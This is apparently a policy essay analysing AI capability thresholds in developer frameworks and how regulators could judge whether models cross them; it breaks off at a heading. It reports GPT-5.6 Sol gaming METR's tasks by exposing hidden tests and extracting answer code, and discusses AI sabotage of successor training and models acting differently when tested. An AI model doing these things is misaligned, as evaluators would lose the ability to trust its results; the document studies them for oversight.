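The driving levels were a model for the "Levels of AGI" that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed and last revised in September 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, rate systems on two scales. One is generality, which separates systems for a clearly scoped task from those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other is performance:

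| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

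From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group contains only adults who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In the September 2023 classification, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging overall, because it was still weak at mathematics and unreliable on facts.

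Morris and colleagues don't say how many tasks count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. They don't propose a list of tasks either, and they want any future list to keep growing. It is therefore easier to rule a level out than to confirm it. A tester can show that a system is below a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if one system passes 88% of the tasks and another passes 93%, nobody can say whether either has reached the level. This is a minor flaw in a scheme meant to give researchers a common vocabulary. A law that attached duties to the levels, however, would have to fix the share and the list, and companies would have good reason to dispute both.

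On this scale, moving from the 50th percentile to the 99th is a difference in degree, but it can be a difference in kind for a rule that relies on experts being scarce. Suppose 50,000 people have the training to work on a certain dangerous virus. 25,000 of them outperform a system at the 50th percentile, but only 500 outperform one at the 99th. Once a system reaches the 99th percentile, a government that monitors the top few hundred specialists can no longer assume that a dangerous project would have to recruit one of them. A regulator who uses percentiles therefore also needs to know how many people are above a given percentile and which rules depend on that number being small.

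Morris and colleagues mention skills unlike any human's only at the top level, reasoning that a system able to do what no human can would outperform everyone by definition. Their possible examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals. But a system can also reach the top level by doing a familiar task better than anyone, as the chess program Stockfish does. Regulators would not need a new rule if Stockfish beat the world champion by an even wider margin.

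### How much people leave to the machine

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale, because a system's capability doesn't determine how people use it. A driving school may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are common. Each of the six autonomy levels comes with examples of the risks it introduces:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
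| 0. No AI | The human does everything | None beyond the existing ones |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
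| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | The AI works on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The step from Collaborator to Expert resembles the step from Level 2 to Level 3 in driving automation. Many rules assume that the person who signs off on work has directed it. Once the AI leads and the person only helps, requiring a second signature adds little, so the step is a difference in kind for those rules.

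The risks in the last column are less useful for deciding when a duty should begin. The table lists misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, only beside full autonomy. Yet a system working as a collaborator could already sabotage a project if its colleagues accepted its code without reading it closely. The researchers also link risks to the performance levels, and usefully note that a higher level can remove some risks. An Expert general system would probably threaten more jobs than a Competent one but botch fewer tasks. They expect most of the extreme risks at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and say a full analysis of the risks at each level is still to be done.

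### How much AI speeds up AI research

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt prefers to define levels by a single effect. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), he calls a system a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster. He chose this effect because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly lead to much more capable systems.

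The definition fixes the baseline as employees who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running its AI as on salaries, and it has a reasonable time, such as six months, to learn to use the system. Greenblatt's next level is the 10x AI. Above that is AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. His last level is AI that is far beyond humans at nearly everything, which he thinks is very hard to say anything about.

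The step from 3x to 10x is a difference in degree. If a company has an engineer read every change an AI system makes to its training code, it can hire more engineers as the number of changes grows. But once the system outdoes the best experts, hiring more readers will not help much, because none of them can judge the work as well as the system that did it. Outdoing the best experts is therefore a difference in kind for any safeguard that depends on expert review.

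Faster researchers speed up AI progress by a smaller factor than their own speedup, partly because they also need chips for their experiments. Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of progress comes from better software and that the rest does not depend on this kind of research. He guesses that with a 3x AI, the shortage of chips cancels a quarter of the gain in software speed, reducing it from 2 to 1.5. Software then improves 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 times as fast as before, and overall progress is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI, he estimates that overall progress is 3.2 times as fast, or 2.8 times if chips matter more and 4.6 times if they don't matter at all.

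A commenter pointed out that the definition might wrongly count an old model that only graded answers as more than a 2x AI. Developers train reasoning models with the help of other AI models, which produce data and grade answers, and employees who thought twice as fast could perhaps not have replaced this help. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then objected that the narrower definition could miss a system that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerated sharply. The exchange led to a suggestion to count either a doubling of human-type research labour or an overall speed-up of more than 1.5 times. Anyone who applies Greenblatt's levels must estimate how a company would have fared without the AI,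 even though the levels look more exact than the percentiles.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

Developers' own risk management frameworks mostly set their thresholds by the harm a system makes possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two thresholds in terms close to a difference in degree and a difference in kind. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches High, and also during development for a system that reaches Critical.

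The change in timing matters as much as the change in harm. Safeguards that begin at release, such as screening customers' requests, cannot protect anyone from damage a model causes during training, so for those safeguards the Critical threshold is a difference in kind. The High threshold can also be more than a difference in degree. If a model enabled a novice to make a known weapon, it would open an existing pathway to people who could not use it before.

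Each category has its own definitions in addition to the two general ones, and these differ in what they measure. For AI self-improvement, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Like Greenblatt's measure, this is a gain in productivity. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which the company designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, explains that a Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This definition specifies both a harm and how the work is divided between person and model, so a model that did equally well but needed an expert's guidance throughout would not meet it.

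The same label can also carry different duties depending on the risk category. According to the commentary, High requires security controls in all three categories, but safeguards against misuse only for biology, chemistry and cyber. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical when the commentary appeared, so at that point the threshold only described a model's capabilities.

OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 version dropped the lower two. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, grants that the dropped levels had no practical effect, since everyone agreed that Medium models could be released, but regrets losing them because they gave people a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was. A regulator can use a fine scale to describe models and impose new duties at only a few thresholds on it.

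The definitions of High and Critical may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or had crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, and its September post on Astra still used the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

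### A return to scores

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different type of threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Developers would use a measure called perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. OpenAI did not name a figure.

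Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of 2.2 at which Du and colleagues saw performance start to climb is a perplexity of about 9. Like the loss, it is therefore on different scales for models with different tokenizers. Developers could partly correct for this by testing all models on the same unpublished text and counting per character instead of per token. Even then, a small improvement in perplexity would not show which skills a model had gained.

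The monitoring condition is the more promising part because it depends on whether a particular safeguard still works, which is the fourth test for a difference in kind. If the two parts worked together, developers would use a perplexity figure to decide when to stop and check the safeguard, and the result would determine whether they could continue. A regulator who kept only the figure, because it is easier to write down, would be measuring only a difference in degree.

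### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds, two of them for weapons. A system reaches the first if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

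The second is for new types of chemical or biological weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A system reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The system must let such a team do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

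Both thresholds look like differences in kind. The first makes an existing pathway available to new people, and the second opens a new pathway. Yet Anthropic recommends "similar measures" for the second, made strong enough to hold against well-staffed and well-funded attackers. If Anthropic is right that better filters and better security will be enough, the safeguards differ only in degree, and a new kind of harm does not always require a new kind of safeguard.

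The third threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. This is a different kind of risk for a company whose safeguards are all designed to stop customers and thieves.

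Half of that definition describes how people use a system, so a company could cross the threshold with a model it has had for a year by giving it access to more of the company's code and checking less of its work. A regulator who looked only at new models would miss this. Anthropic therefore heads its list "capability or usage threshold", whereas Morris and colleagues argue that a level should depend on a system's potential and not on its deployment. Potential is the better basis for comparing models, but access matters just as much for deciding when sabotage becomes possible.

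The fourth threshold is for systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean at least doubling in rate.

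### What "double the rate of progress" means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate does not mean doubling the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain in a year, and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly gain has to be 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be only about a third faster than the baseline:

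| Gain in one year | Time needed for a 9-fold gain | Rate compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 12 months | 1 |
| 18-fold | about 9 months | 1.3 |
| 81-fold | 6 months | 2 |

Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough either, because doubling one input does not necessarily double the output. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, with a quarter of the gain lost to the chip shortage, researchers would have to work a little over four times faster to double overall progress.

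Anthropic sets further conditions. The new rate must be double what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The automation of research, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. Epoch AI's index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024, but the likely cause was a new way of training models, so the change would not have met the test.

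Because the threshold requires progress to beat the historical rate, AI could double the rate of progress without meeting it. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year, and that AI keeps it at 9-fold. Each year then brings two years' worth of 3-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic chose this deliberately in July 2026. It wants to detect the point at which AI's self-improvement begins to run away, and it argues that a steady trend may well stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but a regulator worried about how much control humans still have over AI research would want a threshold that this case does meet.

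This was at least the fifth wording in under two years. Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could also be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

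### Why Anthropic gave up its ladder of levels

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Morris and colleagues note that the AI Safety Levels were inspired by biosafety levels, the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

Anthropic gave up its single scale of levels in stages. In October 2024 it began using "AI Safety Level" only for a set of safeguards, and no longer for a type of model. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building a model at the current one, because its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For instance, a model might be able to automate research long before it could help anyone with a new weapon. On a single scale, the developer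 would have to either overstate the model's danger with weapons or understate its research ability.

Since 2026 Anthropic has used the levels only for safeguards it already has in place. It found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities. Anthropic says a developer should instead make a strong argument that certain people, or the AI system itself, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold determines whom the argument must cover. The first weapon threshold requires it to cover individuals and small teams, and the threshold for automated research requires it to also cover state-backed groups and the company's own staff, up to the chief executive.

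Asking for a strong argument instead of listed controls lets developers use safeguards that nobody has invented yet. But an argument is harder to check than a listed control, because two competent people may disagree about whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

### A threshold set by cost

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer mitigates that risk. In the February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached one of the cyber levels if it could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

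The importance of a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack depends on the starting cost, so a threshold defined by such a fall should also state a price. If the cost falls from $50 million to $5 million, mostly the same well-funded groups can afford the attack, and a bank can probably strengthen its existing defences. If it falls from $50,000 to $5,000, many individuals can afford the attack, and organisations that had nothing worth $50,000 to steal may need serious defences for the first time.

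### Which steps differ in kind

Because the answer depends on the rule, the last column of this table also names the rule or safeguard in question.

| Framework and step | What changes | Degree or kind |
|---|---|---|
| Driving automation, 1 to 2 | Work: the car both steers and controls its speed | Degree, for the driver's duty to watch |
| Driving automation, 2 to 3 | Work: the car watches the road | Kind, for the same duty |
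| Levels of AGI, Competent to Expert | Score: from the 50th to the 90th percentile | Degree, unless a rule relies on experts being scarce |
| Levels of AGI, Exceptional to Superhuman | Score, and possibly skills no human has | Kind only where the skills are new |
| Autonomy, Collaborator to Expert | Work: the AI leads | Kind, for rules that hold the person in charge responsible |
| AI research labour, 3x to 10x | Score: research labour speeds up further | Degree, for expert review |
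| AI research labour, 10x to AI that beats top experts | Work: human help stops mattering | Kind, for expert review |
| Preparedness Framework, High to Critical | Harm: new pathways | Kind, for safeguards that begin at release |
| OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | Score, with a check on monitoring | Degree for perplexity, kind if monitoring fails |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, known to new weapons | Harm: new weapons, stronger attackers | Kind for the harm, degree for filters and security |
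| Responsible Scaling Policy, sabotage | Harm: the AI system is the source | Kind, for safeguards aimed at outsiders |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, doubled progress | Score: the rate of progress | Degree, though meant to catch the start of a runaway process |
| Critical Capability Levels, cheaper attacks | Score: cost falls tenfold | Degree, unless cost was what kept people out |

Except for the first step in driving, every step that moves work from people to machines is a difference in kind for some rule, because many rules depend on a person watching, deciding or checking. Steps based on scores are easier to measure, but telling whether one will make a rule fail also requires a fact about the world, such as the number of experts or the price of an attack.

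### Writing a threshold that others can apply

A threshold is hard to apply if careful people can read the same evidence and disagree about what the words require. Anthropic's first weapon threshold has this problem because it requires that a system "significantly help" and that the weapon have "serious potential". Its second is better because it specifies an actor (a team with money and recent PhDs), a baseline (the best AI models of 2023), and a result (the team designs and deploys the weapon without any of the few hundred specialists). Testers can observe that result in principle, although they will have to use a harmless substitute.

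Naming the actor matters because the same model may be useless to a beginner, a great help to a graduate, and little help to a professional who can already do the job. If a framework doesn't name the actor, a developer could test only professionals and truthfully report no uplift, even if the model greatly helps graduates.

The baseline is the easiest part of a threshold to forget. If 10% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2023, 25% with today's public AI models, and 28% with a new model, the new model would nearly triple the 2023 success rate but add only 3 percentage points to today's. A developer deciding whether its own release makes things worse would want the comparison with today's models, while a regulator deciding whether a rule written in 2023 still works would need the comparison with 2023. If the threshold doesn't specify a baseline, each can choose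 the figure it prefers.

Here is a vague threshold of a common type:

> The model can provide significant assistance with serious cyberattacks.

Any model that explains how networks function arguably meets it, and a developer could argue that none does, since a determined attacker might have managed without the model. With an actor, a baseline and a result, it might read:

> With the model, a team of two computing graduates who have never worked in security can take full control of a defended company network within 40 hours in at least one attempt in five. With only the AI tools publicly available in January 2025, such teams succeed in fewer than one attempt in fifty.

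The figures are only illustrations, and "defended" would need its own definition, covering at least whether the software is up to date and whether staff respond to alarms. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so a result like Mythos Preview's would not meet this threshold. The trial would also have to be fairly large, because in a trial with ten teams, a model exactly at the threshold would fail with all of them about one time in nine.

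The threshold should not specify the test network. Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they represent, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A law could define the threshold in the words above and let an authority update the test network as defences improve.

Even a precise threshold can be in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 the company changed it to a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer bring those safeguards into force automatically. Anthropic had concluded that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require them. Whoever drafts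 the threshold for the two graduates should be able to name the defence that stops working once they succeed. For a small waterworks, that defence might be the assumption that nobody skilled enough to break in would bother.

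## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Once a threshold is in writing, someone has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the choice of tests open because the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which ones will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

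A regulator can check a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold by retracing the steps behind it. The evaluator chooses tests, elicits the model's best performance on them, compares the results with what people achieve without the model, leaves a margin for error, and then decides despite the remaining doubt. In biology, the available tests tend to be too easy or too slow, and in AI research, different measurements of the same model give conflicting results.

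### Choosing tests

Most judges start with a quick test, such as a set of questions about laboratory methods. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is over the line for helping novices make a biological weapon. The model passes a test that 90% of models over the line would pass, but so would 60% of models under it. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are over the line and 90 of these pass, while 540 of the 900 under the line pass too. So 630 models pass, and only 90 of them, about 14%, are over the line. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

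P(over the line, given a pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

The regulator would have learned much more from a failure. Of the 370 models that fail, only 10 are over the line, so the probability would have dropped to 2.7%. A harder test, which few models under the line can pass, is better at proving danger:

| Test | Models over the line that pass | Models under the line that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
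|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

The pass rates are the weak point of this method. Measuring them would require trying the test on many models already known to have crossed the threshold, and nobody has those. The rates are therefore guesses, and the regulator should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable guesses.

A pass on the easy test shows neither a low nor a high risk, which leaves the regulator in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic reached in biology. More tests of the same type would not help much. A second pass would raise the probability to only 20% even if the two tests were independent, and they probably aren't, because two sets of biology questions largely measure the same knowledge.

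Another option is to look for a skill that the task requires and the model lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon, partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a good argument if every route to the weapon requires the missing skills, but it fails if the team using the model can supply those skills itself or buy software that does.

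### Getting the model to do its best

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model could have passed with better tools, more time or a more skilled user. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the background conditions that define an evaluation, including the model's settings, its tools, and how much text or how many queries it may use. The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed how much such conditions can affect results.

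Testers also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's raw reasoning for testing (METR, 2026).

Testers must also make enough attempts. After n failures in a row, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten failures, the rate could still be as high as 26%, and it takes about 60 to bring the limit down to 5%. The threshold for the two computing graduates is success in one attempt in five, which would take 14 failures in a row to rule out. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that this may be more common than the company believes.

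### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Anthropic also supported a slower and more realistic test, the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this type of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 worked with the internet alone, and the other 77 people also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

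The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the gap (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because how well people were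 doing may have affected whether they kept coming.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a post hoc statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some reduction in success, but the estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

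AI may still help novices, because the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The regulator can put this into the earlier calculation. Suppose that being over the line means doubling those odds. A trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time for a model over the line, and about 95% of the time for a model that doesn't help. The null result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is over the line by 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. These odds were 1 to 6 after the quick test and are now about 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The passed test and the null result almost exactly cancel out, so after eight weeks of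 laboratory work the regulator's estimate is about what it was before either test.

Participants may have got less out of the models than a more practised user would. Their training in using AI lasted four hours, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone apparently didn't help. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences, and newer models may get these right. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

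The trial also left out parts of a real project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, never combining them into one process. The trial therefore measured whether AI helps with particular skills. A novice who masters all of them might still be unable to set up a laboratory or buy the materials.

### A margin for slow results

The trial began in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, the newest models would be four times as good when the results came out as when the trial began. A tested model would then have to be below the threshold by a factor of four for the trial to show that its successors were below it too.

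A developer can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The right margin depends on how much a model could improve before the next test and how far the last test might have underestimated the current model.

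### Three time horizons for one model

AI research should be easier to test than biology, because testers can give a model software tasks and let a computer mark the answers. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon this way in June 2026, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with these attempts:

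| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a rule took effect at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, Sol would probably be below the threshold by the standard method and above it by the other two. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. For a regulator who wants to know what Sol can do, the resulting 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have finished the task properly without it. But the 270 hours from counting cheating as success is too high, since finding the answer to a task that takes a person weeks is not the same as doing the task. Discarding the cheating attempts is a compromise, but the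 interval is very wide because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This approach is reasonable when models are far below the threshold, but when they are close to it, a small advance could be enough to cross it.

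Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI, because it supplied the other scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and says its conclusions did not change as a result. It also says the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure the automation of research directly, by tracking how much of its own research AI does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's R&D Automation Index rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more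 than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Carro and colleagues note that a judge model should ideally come from a different family than the model it evaluates, because models tend to rate their own output more highly.

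The bias may be smaller here because the judge rated who had done the work, not how good it was. But Claude also gathered the evidence, so a mistake about its own role could affect both the evidence and the rating. Anthropic could check this with little effort by having some of its researchers, and another developer's model, re-rate a few hundred of the tasks.

Even an accurate index would measure the share of the work that Claude leads, not how fast the company works. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74% as long, so the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to supervise what it leads. The share could therefore rise from under 1% to 26% without the pace of progress doubling.

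On 22 September, five days after publishing the index, Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures of progress "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The system card also describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

### From no doubling to a threshold met

Anthropic's position changed within seven weeks. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

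On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cites its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress" and not the observed abilities of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

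Zinner points out that the prospectus and the system card don't contradict each other, because the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus relies on a forecast for Anthropic's research as a whole. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Counting expectations lets a company prepare safeguards before it has the dangerous model, but it leaves outsiders with only a forecast to examine and nothing to test.

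The September finding is harder to compare with METR's. METR's interval extends well below and well above a doubling, so its data don't show whether progress had doubled. The answer also depends on how the threshold is worded. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of only 1.6, which is not an AI-attributable doubling. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research, and 60% probably is. A regulator who adopts such a threshold should say whether AI must double the rate by itself or only account for a substantial part of the doubling.

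Whether a threshold applies to a model or to the whole company can also affect whether outside review is required. Anthropic's policy requires that review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. If the company as a whole is judged to have crossed the threshold but the current model is not, this wording may not require the review.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for these measurements. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps their own work. METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered how much AI could speed up research before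 fully automating it.

In the November investigation, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures may be right, because researchers' productivity and the rate of progress are different things, but a regulator could not have calculated one from the other.

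The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

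### Deciding with a small probability

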